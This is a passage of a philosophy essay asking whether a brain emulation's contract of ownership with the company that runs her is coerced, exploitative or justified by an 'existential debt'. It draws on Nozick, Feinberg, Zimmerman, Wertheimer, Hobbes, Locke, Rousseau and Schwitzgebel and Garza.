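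Kiener reports that Olsaretti judges whether an option is acceptable by an objective list of needs rather than the chooser's tastes, so someone who can't bear any drink but champagne still chooses champagne voluntarily. Being stopped is unacceptable by any such standard. If Ines signs Contract A to avoid it, she resembles Daisy. If she would have picked A even with Contract B available, perhaps because she dislikes handling money and can't imagine wanting to leave, she resembles Wendy. Few people would choose A for those reasons.

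On Olsaretti's account, Ines's choice can be non-voluntary even if nobody has done anything to her. De Jasay's hostile review of Olsaretti's book, *Trying the Free Market. Part II. Unacceptable*, objects that in her scheme people can be forced although nobody forces them. Olsaretti would not regard this as a mistake, since she says that what makes a coerced choice non-voluntary "is exactly what also makes other types of limited choices non-voluntary". But calling Ines's choice non-voluntary then doesn't by itself accuse the company of wrongdoing. Nor does it show that her agreement is invalid, because the patient with the ruptured appendix also has no acceptable alternative, and her consent is valid. Olsaretti's account therefore needs some further premise to show that Ines's agreement doesn't bind her.

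### An operator with the only copy

Zimmerman looks for that further premise in what the proposer has done. He imagines an island with two factories, both offering worse jobs than a worker could get on the mainland. One factory owner kidnaps a man from the mainland, leaves him on the island's beach and returns the next day to offer him work as an alternative to starving. The other owner, who had no part in the kidnapping, reaches the man before the kidnapper returns and makes an equally bad offer. Zimmerman says that both owners exploit the man, but only the kidnapper coerces him, because only he has kept the man from something better.

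On Zimmerman's account, an offer coerces someone if the proposer prevents her from being in a feasible situation that she would strongly prefer to her present one. If he is actively preventing that situation, its cost to him doesn't make it infeasible. Freeing slaves is feasible even if their owner would lose a fortune. The proposer also doesn't need to have caused the original trouble. A slave owner who did not enslave anyone himself still coerces his slaves if he stops them from escaping.

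Feinberg replies that the man on the beach has the same choice whichever owner reaches him first. That is true, but it matters less if the complaint is against the company, because it is then reasonable to ask what the company did to Ines.

Suppose the company holds the only copy of Ines's file and offers her Contract A. Another operator would gladly run her under Contract B, but the company won't release the file to anyone. Contract B is feasible, because copying a file costs almost nothing and the other operator is willing to pay for the rest. Zimmerman would therefore have to decide whether the company prevents Ines from having Contract B or merely fails to help her get it.

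If a man secretly buys up all the penicillin and then charges a sick customer an outrageous price, Zimmerman is inclined to say that he coerces her. If an accident destroys everyone else's stock and the surviving owner charges the same price, he only exploits her. By this standard, whether the company coerces Ines depends on how it came to have the only copy of her. Paying the clinic to delete its backup would be like buying up the penicillin, whereas a fire that destroyed the backup would be like the accident.

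But an owner who gives away a dose of penicillin has one fewer to sell, whereas the company could release a copy of Ines and still have her on its own hardware. It would lose only its position as the one operator she can deal with. Holding on to that position looks more like blocking her access to other operators than like keeping one's own goods.

Zimmerman doesn't settle where the line falls between preventing an alternative and not helping. He describes workers in Youngstown, Ohio, who tried to buy a steel plant that its owner was closing. A study had found the plant viable, but the workers couldn't raise the money. He says that controlling capital in this way meets one condition for coercion if it counts as preventing an alternative, but that if it only counts as not helping, the wage offers workers get are at most exploitative.

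In Ines's case, preventing is easier to tell apart from not helping once she is running. While her file is in storage, the other operator needs the company to send a copy, and the company can describe its refusal as not helping. Once Ines is running and has a network connection, she might be able to send the copy herself. To keep her, the company would then have to block her, like the slave owner who prevents escapes. So on Zimmerman's account too, starting her can turn the company's proposal from a hard offer into a coercive one.

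Zimmerman tries to reach these verdicts without first deciding who has a right to what. This matters for Ines because Nozick's account in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* can't be applied to her case until somebody settles who owns the scan. Zimmerman tests his account on a woman who needs a car to earn her living. In one version, a man steals her car and will return it if she does a disagreeable task, which is plainly coercive. In the other, she had stolen the car from him years earlier, and he takes it back before making the same proposal. Zimmerman isn't sure about the second version, but thinks a good theory could justify calling it coercive. If he is right, the company might coerce Ines even if it owns her file.

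The company's reasons may also matter. Zimmerman compares a prosecutor who brings a serious charge because he can prove it, and later offers a plea bargain, with one who brings the charge to frighten the defendant into a deal. He thinks only the second offer is coercive. A company that keeps Ines's file private because she requested it in her will has a better defence than one that keeps it private to shut out competitors.

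If nobody else would run Ines on any terms, Zimmerman's complaint no longer applies. The company could still offer her Contract B itself, but if it doesn't, it is only failing to give her something better.

### Verdicts on the four occasions

The table applies each theory to Contract A on each of the four occasions for an ownership agreement. It assumes that nobody had promised to run Ines and that an original who signs for a copy stays free herself.

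| | Ines signs before the scan | A running original signs for a copy | The company starts her, asks, and stops her if she refuses | She has run for years and must sign or stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nozick (1969) | Offer | Offer | Threat if operators ought to keep running her, or usually would | Threat |
| Wertheimer | Not coerced | Not coerced | Coerced if stopping her is wrong | Coerced if stopping her is wrong |
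| Feinberg | Coercive if she is dying, but consent usually valid | Not coercive | Coercive, and consent probably invalid | Coercive, and consent invalid |
| Zimmerman | Coercive only if the company keeps better operators away | Not coercive | Coercive if someone else would run her on better terms and the company keeps her from them | Coercive |
| Olsaretti | Not voluntary if she signs only to escape death | Voluntary | Not voluntary if she signs only to avoid being stopped | Not voluntary if she signs only to avoid being stopped |

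The agreement that a running original makes for her copy is not coerced under any of the five theories, but only because the original loses nothing by refusing. Whether the copy agreed is not a factor in any of them, even though the company will own the copy.

The verdicts in the last column are the firmest, because after several years Ines can reasonably expect to go on running. But a company could weaken them by telling every mind on its first day that the company may stop running it at the end of any month. Ines could then no longer claim to expect to continue, though the company might still have a duty to let her. Nozick's rule would allow her to appeal to that duty, but a test based only on expectations would not.

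### Whether people in need can still bargain

Defenders of Contract A can reply that if every hard bargain counts as coerced, people in need cannot make binding agreements. A refugee selling her jewellery to pay for a passage has no good alternative either. If courts refuse to enforce her sale, nobody will buy from her, and she won't get away. Likewise, if Ines could not make a valid agreement, no company would run her.

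Feinberg discusses a case that shows how broadly coercion can be understood. During the First World War the United States government urgently needed ships, and Bethlehem Steel built them on terms that gave it extraordinary profits at no risk. The government later sued to get out of the contract. The Supreme Court upheld it, but Justice Felix Frankfurter dissented, arguing that the government's need for ships had forced it to accept the terms. If a government at war can be coerced into a contract in this way, hardly anyone who needs something badly can make a binding one.

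The reply is weakest against Nozick and Wertheimer. On Nozick's account, a hard bargain that improves on both baselines is an offer, and on Wertheimer's, a proposal that wrongs nobody can't coerce. So the refugee's buyer doesn't coerce her, provided he didn't cause her flight and has no duty to help her for free. Zimmerman objects that a moral definition makes coercion uninteresting, because we have to decide that someone acted wrongly before we can know that anyone was coerced. This is less of a problem in Ines's case, because whether a company may stop a mind it has just started is a narrower question than whether it may own that mind, and people who disagree about ownership might agree about stopping.

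Zimmerman's view can also allow hard bargaining. A factory owner who merely finds the man on the beach can offer him terrible wages without coercing him, but he would be coercing him if he sank the boats. Similarly, the company may ask Ines to accept Contract A as long as it lets her file go to anyone who will offer her better terms. A company that expects no better offer loses nothing by agreeing to this condition.

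Feinberg accepts that many people in need make coerced bargains, but he denies that all those bargains are invalid. In a story he takes from the philosopher Alan Fuchs, the mother of the sick child goes to a rich men's club to beg for money. One man will pay if she becomes his mistress, another if she undresses for him, a third for a kiss and a fourth if she pours him a brandy. Each proposal is harder to refuse than the last because she has to give up less. But Feinberg agrees with Fuchs that she would accept the brandy proposal almost voluntarily. How voluntary her choice is depends on how much she has to give up as well as how badly she needs the money. If the company offered Ines only Contract B, she would find it even harder to refuse than A, but her consent would be more voluntary.

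Olsaretti would say that the refugee's choice is not voluntary, but it doesn't follow that nobody may buy the jewellery. She is objecting to the argument that market outcomes are justified because people chose them. A buyer who pays a fair price can cite the price in his defence, but one who pays a tenth of it can only say that the refugee agreed, which on Olsaretti's view isn't sufficient.

A company that took these arguments seriously would ask Ines to sign before the scan, while she was ill and other operators could still compete for her. It would then never have to threaten to stop running her if she refused. Nozick and Wertheimer would find no coercion in that case, Zimmerman would find none unless the company drove its rivals away, and Feinberg would find some but would usually still treat her consent as valid. Contract A would be unchanged, so anyone who still objected to it would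 have to object to its terms.

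## The view that the agreement is voluntary but exploitative

A company can exploit Ines, which philosophers usually take to mean taking unfair advantage of her, without threatening anybody. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001) gives the example of a hiker lost in the desert who pays $1,000 for a bottle of water. She understands the price and would rather have the water than the money, so she and the seller both gain, but she is worse off than if he had treated her fairly. Ines may be in the same position. Contract A gives her a life she values, and on this view she agrees to it freely, but the company keeps too much.

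### Dividing the surplus

Ines earns 4,800 above her running costs in ten years, and 3,600 of that remains after the company recovers its 1,200. Economists call this remainder the surplus, and neither side would have any of it without a deal. Contracts A and B divide it very differently. The company could also offer a Contract C, under which she pays 25 a month, as in B, but for ten years instead of five.

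| Gains after ten years | Contract A (ownership) | Contract C (ten-year loan) | Contract B (five-year loan) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company | 3,600 | 1,800 | 300 |
| Ines | 0 | 1,800 | 3,300 |

A is one-sided, but so is B. If the company could have lent its 1,200 to somebody else at 9 per cent, the 300 only compensates it for waiting, and Ines gets the whole benefit of the deal. Someone who thinks fairness means equal shares should prefer C. So should someone who accepts the mathematician John Nash's 1950 solution to bargaining problems, which picks the split with the largest product of the two gains. If both sides value money in the same way, that product is 3.24 million for C, 990,000 for B and zero for A.

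The hiker's case is a problem for the view that a fair deal splits the surplus equally. Suppose she values her life at $1 million. The water costs the seller almost nothing, so he gets $1,000 of the surplus and she gets the other 99.9 per cent. If exploiting people means taking most of the surplus, the hiker exploits the seller. The company could likewise argue that Ines exploits it, since she presumably values ten years of life at much more than 3,600. Anyone who measures fairness by shares of the surplus has to leave the value of the hiker's or Ines's life out of the calculation, and justify doing so.

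### The price a competitive market would reach

Alan Wertheimer avoids this difficulty by asking what other buyers and sellers would have agreed. In his 1996 book on exploitation, he argues that a fair price is the one that goods would fetch in a competitive market where both sides are well informed and neither is under undue pressure. Locke similarly thought that if anchors normally sell for £100, a merchant may not charge £5,000 to the captain of a ship in distress. In *Reassessing the Exploitation Charge*, Kuyumcuoğlu restates Wertheimer's test in terms of the surplus, so that a deal is unfair if it divides the surplus differently than such a competitive market would.

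Like the merchant with the anchor, a company that holds the only copy of Ines has no competitors. If several operators could run her, one who demanded 40 a month for ever would lose her to one who asked for 30. Even Contract C earns the lender over 20 per cent a year, so a rival could undercut it and still earn a good return. Competition would push the terms towards those of Contract B, where lenders earn about what they could earn elsewhere. By Wertheimer's test, Ines therefore overpays by roughly 3,300 over ten years under Contract A.

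This calculation assumes that accountants go on earning 100 a month, but Hanson expects copying to push wages down towards running costs. At 9 per cent interest, an operator needs about 15 a month for ten years to recover 1,200. If anyone can start another accountant for 1,200, possibly another instance of Ines, operators will keep doing so until the wage falls to about 75. At that wage, the best loan any lender could offer would take 15 a month and leave her with nothing for ten years, as Contract A does. She would do better under the loan only from the eleventh year, once the debt was repaid. If lenders expected accountants to run for much longer than ten years, they would accept smaller payments, and the wage would fall further.

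Wertheimer could reply that his test is meant to identify only one kind of wrong. He says that a market price may or may not be just, all things considered, but that the person who charges it doesn't take special advantage of anyone. This seems right about an operator who takes 15 a month and only breaks even. But it means the test protects Ines only while emulations are scarce, not when they are plentiful and she has the least bargaining power. Anyone who still thinks something is wrong with her situation has to explain it by something other than the price.

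### Need and respect

According to Kuyumcuoğlu, Ruth Sample finds Wertheimer's test conservative. In a 2003 book, Sample argues that people exploit others when they profit from them without respecting their value as persons. They can do this by neglecting what another person needs for her well-being or by taking advantage of an injustice she has suffered.

Contract A meets some of Ines's needs, since the 60 a month pays for her hardware and electricity, which are her equivalent of food and rent. But she plausibly also needs some assurance that she will still be running next month, and the contract lets the company stop her whenever it likes. A company that had 3,600 to spare and didn't give her that assurance would fail Sample's test. If it promised in writing to run her for as long as she wished, it might pass even if it kept the whole 3,600. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects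 that someone who buys a rich man's yacht for too little treats him unfairly even though he needs nothing. It also points out that two very poor people who trade with each other don't exploit each other merely because neither can meet the other's needs. Similarly, an operator who breaks even at a wage of 75 might not be exploiting an emulation merely because it can't meet her needs.

The injustice test depends on Ines's history. If the company had her backup deleted so that nobody else could run her, it now profits from a wrong it did to her. Hillel Steiner goes further than Sample and thinks exploitation always requires an earlier injustice that worsened the victim's terms. On his view, the company does not exploit Ines if only illness and bad luck put her in this position. Matt Zwolinski disagrees, and imagines a woman stranded in the desert by her own poor planning, whose rescuer demands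 everything she owns. Nobody wronged her before the rescuer arrived, but Zwolinski thinks he still exploits her because of the terms he sets.

### Domination for profit

On Nicholas Vrousalis's account, one person dominates another when he gets her to treat his power over her as her reason for doing what he wants, and he exploits her when he does this to enrich himself. Suppose Ines wants a day off and the company reminds her that it can switch her off. If she works because of that power and the company keeps the proceeds, it exploits her. It would still exploit her if it gave her 20 of the 40 a month, or if wages fell to 75. If a charity owned her and made nothing from her work, it would dominate her without exploiting her.

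On this account, Contract B is different mainly because Ines can leave. But if the lender may switch her off for missing a payment, she works under a similar power for the first 60 months. Someone who takes Vrousalis's view should want the loan to let the lender sue for the money but not switch her off.

Richard Arneson objects that people profit from each other's needs all the time without doing wrong. A sandwich seller profits from a customer's hunger but wrongs her only if the price is unfair. The objection has some force against Contract B, since lending at 9 per cent to someone who wants to be run is a lot like selling lunch to someone who is hungry. It has less force against Contract A, because the customer can leave once she has her sandwich, whereas the company's power over Ines lasts as long as she does, and she has agreed that she can't leave.

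### If the company may leave her in storage

All three theories face the same difficulty. If the company had never started Ines, few people would have blamed it, and she would have been worse off. This argument applies to a file that nobody has started yet, because refusing to deal with a running Ines would mean stopping her.

1. The company may leave Ines in storage.
2. Under Contract A, she and the company are both better off than if it left her there. She agrees to it, and it harms nobody else.
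3. If one side may refuse to deal at all, then a deal that benefits both sides, has their consent and harms nobody else cannot be morally worse than no deal.
4. Whatever is no worse than something permissible is itself permissible.
5. So the company may run Ines under Contract A.

The claim about deals in the third line is called the non-worseness claim. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy applies it to people who sell generators at inflated prices after a natural disaster. These sellers help their customers more than people who stay at home do, yet the sellers are the ones blamed. According to the encyclopedia, most theorists of exploitation doubt the claim, and those who accept it needn't excuse the sellers, since they could conclude instead that the people who stay at home behave worse than we thought. A post on the blog Bleeding Heart Libertarians suggests the same lesson and quotes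 the economist Joan Robinson's remark that it is far more miserable for capitalists to ignore you than to exploit you.

Horton takes this view in *The Exploitation Problem* (2019). Muñoz, in *Exploitation and Effective Altruism*, explains Horton's argument with the case of Bob, who needs $1,000 for treatment to save his eyesight. You will give him the money only if he works in your sweatshop for 100 days, 16 hours a day without breaks. Bob would gladly accept. Horton thinks it would be wrong to exploit Bob and also wrong to keep your money. Bob's labour is worth far more to you than $1,000, so you could shorten his hours and still break even. Horton's principle is that if you can spare someone a significant harm without making yourself or anyone else worse off, and without violating any moral constraint, it is wrong not to.

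Contract B is almost exactly such a deal for a company that could earn 9 per cent elsewhere. Horton's principle would then forbid leaving Ines in storage as well as owning her, so the company could no longer justify owning her on the grounds that ownership is better for her than storage. This argument works only if staying in storage significantly harms her, which people who think of her as a file will deny. The principle is also very demanding, since a company with spare hardware and the files of a thousand people who could repay their costs would wrong all of them by leaving them in storage.

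Muñoz objects that the break-even deal isn't always available. If Ines's trade is so risky that no loan would break even on average, the company can only own her, run her as charity or leave her in storage. Horton could say that owning her is then permissible, but Muñoz doubts that profiting from someone's desperation becomes innocent just because no break-even deal exists.

### A duty to deal fairly

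The more common reply is that the company need not deal with Ines, but if it does, it must deal fairly. *Exploitation's grounding problem* (Ferguson 2024) describes this as the usual understanding of the duty not to exploit. Similarly, nobody has to take in a stray dog, but someone who takes one in and half-starves it does wrong, even if the dog ate less on the street.

Muñoz explains how this can be consistent, using another of Horton's cases. A building is about to collapse on two children. You can save one or both by holding open an escape route, and either way your arms will be crushed. You may save nobody and keep your arms, but if you are going to lose them anyway, you may not save one child and leave the other. Saving one is no worse than saving none, yet it is still wrong, because the loss of your arms excuses saving nobody but not leaving the second child. So Muñoz rejects the assumption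 that whatever is no worse than a permissible act must be permissible. In the same way, the 1,200 and the hardware excuse the company for leaving Ines in storage but not for choosing A over B, since it pays them under both.

The cases differ, however, because saving the second child requires no extra sacrifice, while choosing B over A costs the company 3,300 over ten years. Muñoz admits this and asks why that loss shouldn't count as an excuse too. He concludes that exploitation must be wrong for some reason beyond being ungenerous, and suggests looking for a moral restriction that exploiters violate, as thieves do. A thief can't excuse himself by pointing to the money he would lose by being honest. Vrousalis's theory might supply such a restriction, since the company makes its extra 3,300 through a power that perhaps nobody should have over another person. Equal shares and market prices are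 less promising, because they define the fair division without explaining why the company must accept it at a loss.

Malmqvist, another of the doubters listed by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, writes about clinical research in poor countries, where a further consideration may apply. A drug company gains from an injustice if it pays trial subjects badly because that injustice left them poor, but not if it stays away. Similarly, if somebody wrongfully destroyed Ines's other copies, a company gains from that wrong if it relies on it to insist on Contract A, but not if it leaves her in storage. This is a reason to think a deal can be worse than no deal even when both sides gain, but it doesn't apply if nobody wronged her.

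### Whether operators would then run no one

A company that must offer fair terms or none may choose to offer none, and how likely that is depends on what fairness requires. If it required exactly Contract B's terms, some operators would have good reason to refuse. Suppose there is a one-in-three chance that Ines's trade will collapse after two years, when she has repaid only 600. Under Contract B the company would receive 1,200 on average, which covers what it spent but doesn't compensate it for waiting. Under Contract C it would receive 2,200 on average. A fair price can include payment for risk, so the duty to be fair doesn't require the company to offer the cheapest loan.

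A price that only covers the company's costs, including risk and waiting, is hard to call unfair, so the duty is unlikely to keep Ines in storage because a fair price wouldn't cover those costs. More often, the company could make a reasonable profit on fair terms but would prefer to give its hardware to another saved state that would accept Contract A. If the company owed the same duty to everyone it might run, it would gain nothing by switching. But if some operators ignored the duty, they would have more money to buy hardware, and the scrupulous ones might get none.

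An outsider who can enforce fair terms faces a similar question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that forbidding an exorbitant price can lead a monopolist to charge a reasonable one, because he would still profit. A company with the only copy of Ines is in that position when the wage is 100. If competition has driven the wage down to 75, the company has nothing left to concede, and a rule requiring better terms would leave her in storage.

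So some minds will probably never be run because of the duty. Its supporters can accept this without advising any company to leave Ines in storage rather than own her. Muñoz's position implies only that the company is allowed to choose storage, not that storage is better.

### Whether exploitation cancels consent

Ferguson argues that unfairness alone can't make someone's consent invalid. Deception, threats and extreme pressure can, because they interfere with a person's ability to decide for herself in a way that a low price does not. He imagines an academic with a good salary who takes a badly paid second job to support her photography hobby. She understands the terms, nobody has threatened her, and she could easily do without the job.

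Ferguson also thinks that valid consent removes the wrong of the unfair price. People may give their work away or sell it at a fair price, so it would be odd if they couldn't sell it for something in between. If he is right, it is hard to maintain that Ines's agreement is voluntary but exploitative. The company would wrong her by keeping the 40 a month only if her consent were invalid. Something other than the price would have to make it invalid, so the complaint would be about coercion or deceit.

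The smartwatch example may not apply to Ines, because someone doing a neighbour a favour doesn't want more than $20, while Ines would gladly take more than nothing. Ferguson replies that the other party often can't know which attitude he is dealing with, so if the difference mattered, whether he did wrong would be a matter of luck. The company can't claim that ignorance if Ines asked for Contract B and it refused.

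Ferguson also limits his conclusion to unfair terms, leaving open whether consent can excuse trade in things that nobody should sell. He notes the more widely accepted view that people can rent out their labour but cannot permanently give up control over it. So his argument could show that Ines's agreement settles who gets the 40 a month without showing that it obliges her to stay.

Voiding the contract before the company starts Ines can't help her unless the company or someone else then offers better terms. Faraci (2019), in *Wage Exploitation and the Nonworseness Claim*, argues that we should take seriously the possibility of sometimes allowing wrongdoing in order to do more good. If Ines's consent is valid, the company might be wrong to offer Contract A and a regulator still right to let her sign it. The case for stepping in is stronger if she doesn't know that another operator would offer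 her a loan, because voiding the contract could then get her the terms she would have chosen.

Once Ines is running, an outsider can do more than void the agreement. Justice Everywhere's *What do we owe the victims of exploitation?* argues that victims can have a claim to redress even though they consented and benefited, and that annulling the deal doesn't fully repair the wrong. After five years the company has received 2,400 from Ines. If a court only ends the contract, she leaves with no money. If it gives her what she would have saved under Contract B, she gets 900. If it cancels the deal and lets the company keep only its 1,200, she gets the other 1,200, but the company has earned nothing on the money it lent her. Someone who objects only to the price should ask for something like the 900, and could consistently let the company go on owning her at a fairer rate. To argue for her release,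 an outsider would need to object to ownership itself, as Mill and Vrousalis do.

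## The view that giving someone existence gives no claim to own them

In *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences*, Schwitzgebel and Garza (2015) deny that anyone may kill or subjugate a being to collect an "existential debt", the obligation it supposedly owes for having been given existence. A company that owned Ines might claim such a debt. It might say that her signature hardly matters, because without the company she would still be a file in storage. It might add that she has everything, including the ability to complain, because the company started her, so her work is a fair return, and she has nothing to resent if her life is good on balance.

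The company could mean that Ines owes it for her existence whether or not she agreed to anything. Her consent would then be unnecessary, and the company would also own copies of her that nobody had ever asked. Or it could mean that it gave her existence in exchange for her agreement, in which case its claim still depends on her consent.

### Captives, children and pigs

Hobbes argues in *Leviathan* (1651) that a promise extorted by fear can bind. In chapter 14, he says that a man who promises an enemy his service in return for his life is bound because he has received the benefit of life. In chapter 20, he applies this to war, arguing that a victor gains authority over a captive only when the captive promises to serve in return for his life and the liberty of his body. A captive kept in chains has promised nothing, and Hobbes thinks he may break out, and even kill his master, without wronging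 him.

Hobbes treats children in much the same way. He denies that a father gains authority over a child by begetting the child. If a mother abandons her baby and a stranger feeds it, the authority goes to the stranger, because Hobbes supposes that everyone promises obedience to whoever has the power to save or destroy him.

On this account, the company's claim on Ines comes from keeping her running, and would pass to anybody who took over her hosting. Hobbes also says that a captive in chains owes his captor nothing. If the company cuts Ines off from the network so that she can't send a copy of herself to another operator, it is treating her like that captive, which weakens its claim.

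Pufendorf comes closer to the idea of a debt. Jorati (2019), in *Leibniz on Slavery and the Ownership of Human Beings*, explains that European writers of the time mostly agreed that people could become slaves by consent or by capture in a just war, but disagreed about whether anyone could be born a slave. Pufendorf reports the general custom that a slave's child belongs to the mother's owner, and gives the arguments for it. One is that the child would never have been born if the owner had killed the mother, as the right of war allowed. Another is that the mother owns nothing, so only the owner's property can feed the child. Pufendorf concludes that the child may not run away, although the owner has no excuse for treating it more harshly than a servant hired for life.

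The child in this argument has promised nothing, and it owes its labour partly because someone could have prevented its existence and didn't. But Pufendorf doesn't let parents reason this way. Although a child comes from its parents' substance, he says, it has the same human standing as they do, so they can wrong it and may not kill it. He thinks grown children who have left home still owe their parents respect for the gift of life, and that hardly any of them ever repay this debt in full. Yet the father's authority over them has ended, so the debt gives him no right to command them.

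His main remaining reason for treating the slave's child differently is the cost of food. He says the child's later work is generally worth little more than its keep cost. If so, the master is only recovering an expense and has no further claim once the work has covered it.

The English royalist Robert Filmer thought that parents own their children. Jorati describes how the philosopher Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz took up the question around 1703. Leibniz listed ordinary ways to come to own something, including producing it, improving something unowned, and getting it from its rightful owner. Parents produce their children and improve them by education, so Filmer's conclusion seems to follow. The company could make a similar case for owning Ines, since it produced the running instance and perhaps bought the file from the clinic.

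In 1896 the English critic Leslie Stephen applied the same thought to pigs, joking that nobody has a stronger interest in the demand for bacon than the pig, because without it there would be no pigs. A company could likewise tell Ines that nobody gains more than she does from the demand for cheap accountants.

### Locke, Hutcheson and Salt

In his *First Treatise of Government* (1689), written against Filmer, Locke attacks the argument that fathers have power over their children because they gave them life. He answers that God made the child. He challenges any father who thinks he made his child to list the parts he made, explain how this "engine" thinks, and mend it when it goes wrong. He adds that most fathers were thinking only of satisfying an appetite. Even if begetting did give power, he argues, the mother would have at least an equal share of it.

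Locke's argument is a fairly good reply to a company that has copied a brain. A scan can reproduce Ines without anyone understanding how she thinks, and the company didn't give her the memories or training that make her worth running. If everyone who helped to make her had a share in her, her parents and teachers would have a better claim than the company. But Locke accepts that making someone can give ownership, since he thinks people belong to God because God made them. An engineer who had designed a mind part by part and could repair it would meet Locke's challenge, and on his principle might own it.

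Francis Hutcheson, who taught moral philosophy in Glasgow in the 1730s and 1740s, gives a reply that doesn't depend on who created whom. Defenders of slavery said that captives would have been killed if nobody could buy them, and so owed their lives and everything else to the buyers. Hutcheson accepts this for the sake of argument and compares the buyers with people who rescue a neighbour from murderers, ransom him from pirates or cure him of a deadly disease. They should get their expenses back, with generous payment for their trouble and skill, but nobody thinks they own the people they saved.

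Garrett, in *Gew gaws, baubles, frivolous objects, and trinkets*, notes that Hutcheson and his Glasgow predecessor Gershom Carmichael both greatly narrowed Pufendorf's justification of slavery and held that slaves' children are born free. Hutcheson even disliked the idea of charging a destitute child extra for the risk of never being repaid, as lenders did when they financed a voyage.

On Hutcheson's reasoning, Ines owes the company an ordinary debt. It spent 1,200 to start her and can ask for that back, plus something for risk and trouble, which is roughly what Contract B gives it. Under Contract A she keeps paying long after she has repaid that amount. To count the later payments as debt, the company would have to charge for what her life is worth to her instead of what it cost to start. By that standard, a doctor who cures a young man of a fatal infection could claim everything the man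 earns until he dies.

The campaigner Henry Salt answered Stephen in "The Logic of the Larder" (1914). He thought it nonsense to say that coming into existence benefits an animal. Someone who is already alive may be glad of it, he wrote, but "he must first have the terra firma of existence to argue from". He added that if breeding an animal is a kindness to it, almost any later treatment of it can be excused as part of the bargain. Slave-breeders had made the same argument, and parents could use it to justify nearly anything they did to their children.

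Salt's point about non-existence doesn't fit Ines very well, since she had a life before the scan and may have badly wanted more of it. His point about what the reasoning would allow still applies, even if being started is a great benefit to her. Defenders of the debt can require that the life be worth living, which rules out breeding people for torture but not owning them or killing them painlessly when they become expensive.

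### When the operator may refuse

In Book I, chapter 4 of *The Social Contract* (1762), Jean-Jacques Rousseau attacks the kind of bargain Hobbes defends, in which a captive gives up his liberty to the victor who spares his life. He argues that war is a relation between states, so a soldier who has laid down his weapons is just a man again, and nobody has a right to his life. The victor who spares him lets him keep what was already his, and so gives him nothing in exchange for his liberty.

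The company will say that its position is different because it has a right to leave Ines in storage. If that is true, it can offer to run her, and Rousseau's objection doesn't apply to an agreement she signed before the scan. The objection may still apply after the company has started her, because if it has no right to stop her by then, it can offer her only the start of her life in exchange, not the rest. Contract A doesn't promise her more than that anyway, since the company may stop her whenever it likes.

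Locke would also question the company's right to refuse. Elsewhere in the *First Treatise* he says that God requires people with plenty to help those in extreme want. He says someone who withholds this help to make a needy man his vassal is no better than a robber who holds a dagger to the man's throat and offers him "death or slavery". This argument applies to Ines only if she has a claim to be run, as a patient has a claim to treatment. If she does, the company can't demand her freedom in return for running her.

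Rousseau also argues that even a victor with the right to kill does a captive no favour by taking his service in place of his life. The victor has taken something of equal value, and has only found a profitable way of killing him. The captive has to obey for as long as he is forced to and owes the victor nothing more.

The point about favours also applies to the company. If it takes everything Ines will ever earn above her running costs, it has charged her the highest price she could pay, and she doesn't owe it gratitude as well. If it had started her as a gift, she might owe it thanks, but a gift doesn't entitle the giver to own anyone. So the company can't charge her as a seller and also claim, as a benefactor, that she owes it more than she could ever pay.

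The company could drop the claim that Ines owes it a debt and say only that she agreed to be owned in exchange for being run. Rousseau would answer that a slave's life is hardly a life, because giving up liberty means giving up being human. But Ines expects to enjoy her life, so his comparison with killing is unlikely to persuade her. His replies refute the claim of debt, but if the company is entitled to refuse to run her, they don't show that she can't validly agree to the exchange.

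### The robot and the boat

Schwitzgebel and Garza discuss creators who had every right not to create anyone. They imagine a robot with a mind like a human being's, which costs 1,000 dollars to build and 10 dollars a month to maintain. After a couple of years, the owner would rather spend the 10 dollars on a magazine subscription. The robot protests that it deserves to go on existing as much as he does. The owner calls it ungrateful and says that it owes him its life and should be thankful for the time it has had. He adds that he would never have built it if he had known he would be paying for it forever.

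Schwitzgebel and Garza compare this with a defence of eating humanely raised meat. A steer has a happy life on lush hills, and the rancher would never have bred it except to kill it for meat. Its life as a whole has been good, so breeding and killing it may seem acceptable as a package. They aren't sure how well this argument works for farm animals, but they reject it for minds like ours because of a case they think is much closer.

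Ana and Vijay have a son, who lives happily for eight years. On his ninth birthday they decide they would rather buy a boat than go on paying for him. They can't easily find anyone else to look after him, so they kill him painlessly. They say they would have stayed childless if they had known they would have to support him until he was eighteen. They argue that he lived at their pleasure from the beginning and that he had eight good years.

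Ana and Vijay had no duty to have a child, their son would not have existed on other terms, and his life was worth living, but killing him was still murder. So a right to withhold existence doesn't include a right to grant it on whatever terms the creator chooses, and the company can't justify its terms with the same excuses. Schwitzgebel and Garza say that whatever the boy owes his parents, it doesn't entitle them to end his life, and that starting a mind like ours is about as serious and irrevocable a decision as having a child.

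Ana and Vijay would have behaved no better if they had told the boy, as soon as he could understand, that they would keep him only until he was nine. He would then not have expected to grow up, so the wrong can't lie in disappointing that expectation, even though the steer never had it. Similarly, a company can't escape the comparison with Ana and Vijay by warning every mind on its first day that it may be stopped.

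The comparison with Ines is also weaker because the boy never agreed to anything. His case shows that she would not owe the company her life or her freedom merely because it started her, but it leaves open whether she can agree to ownership before the scan.

Ana and Vijay also killed their son, whereas the company wants to keep Ines and put her to work. In a closer case, they let him grow up and then insist that he work for them unpaid for the rest of his life, because that was why they had him. Few people would accept this excuse either, although the philosopher Gregory Kavka's case of a couple who conceive a child to sell it into slavery shows how hard it can be to explain why.

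A company that stops Ines but keeps her file could start her again, which no parent can do. Schwitzgebel and Garza accept that copying can make a death less tragic. If one person splits into five and one of the five dies ten minutes later, they think less is lost than when a unique person dies. The comparison with the boy is therefore strongest if Ines has run for years and the company deletes her when there is no recent backup.

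### Parent, employer or god

Schwitzgebel and Garza then reverse the argument from existential debt. They hold that people who deliberately create such a mind become responsible for its welfare, and so owe it more than they owe a human stranger. Its creators must support it, or at least send it out with a fair chance of a satisfactory life. If they can choose its features, they must not choose ones that doom it to pointless misery. Anyone who buys and launches a mind that somebody else built, or takes one over from an earlier caretaker, has similar duties. That would include a company that obtained Ines's file from a clinic.

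They consider three familiar relationships as models. They think what an employer owes an employee is too little in most cases, though it might be enough if the mind can support itself and enters the relationship willingly. A parent is perhaps the closest model when the mind would not survive without the person who launched it and that person helps shape it as it grows. A god may be the best model when someone has profound control over both the mind and its surroundings. They imagine a simulated world whose operator can adjust the inhabitants' psychology, send disasters, raise the dead and go back to an earlier save. They say such an operator would have a god's obligations, which probably include making sure the inhabitants don't suffer needlessly.

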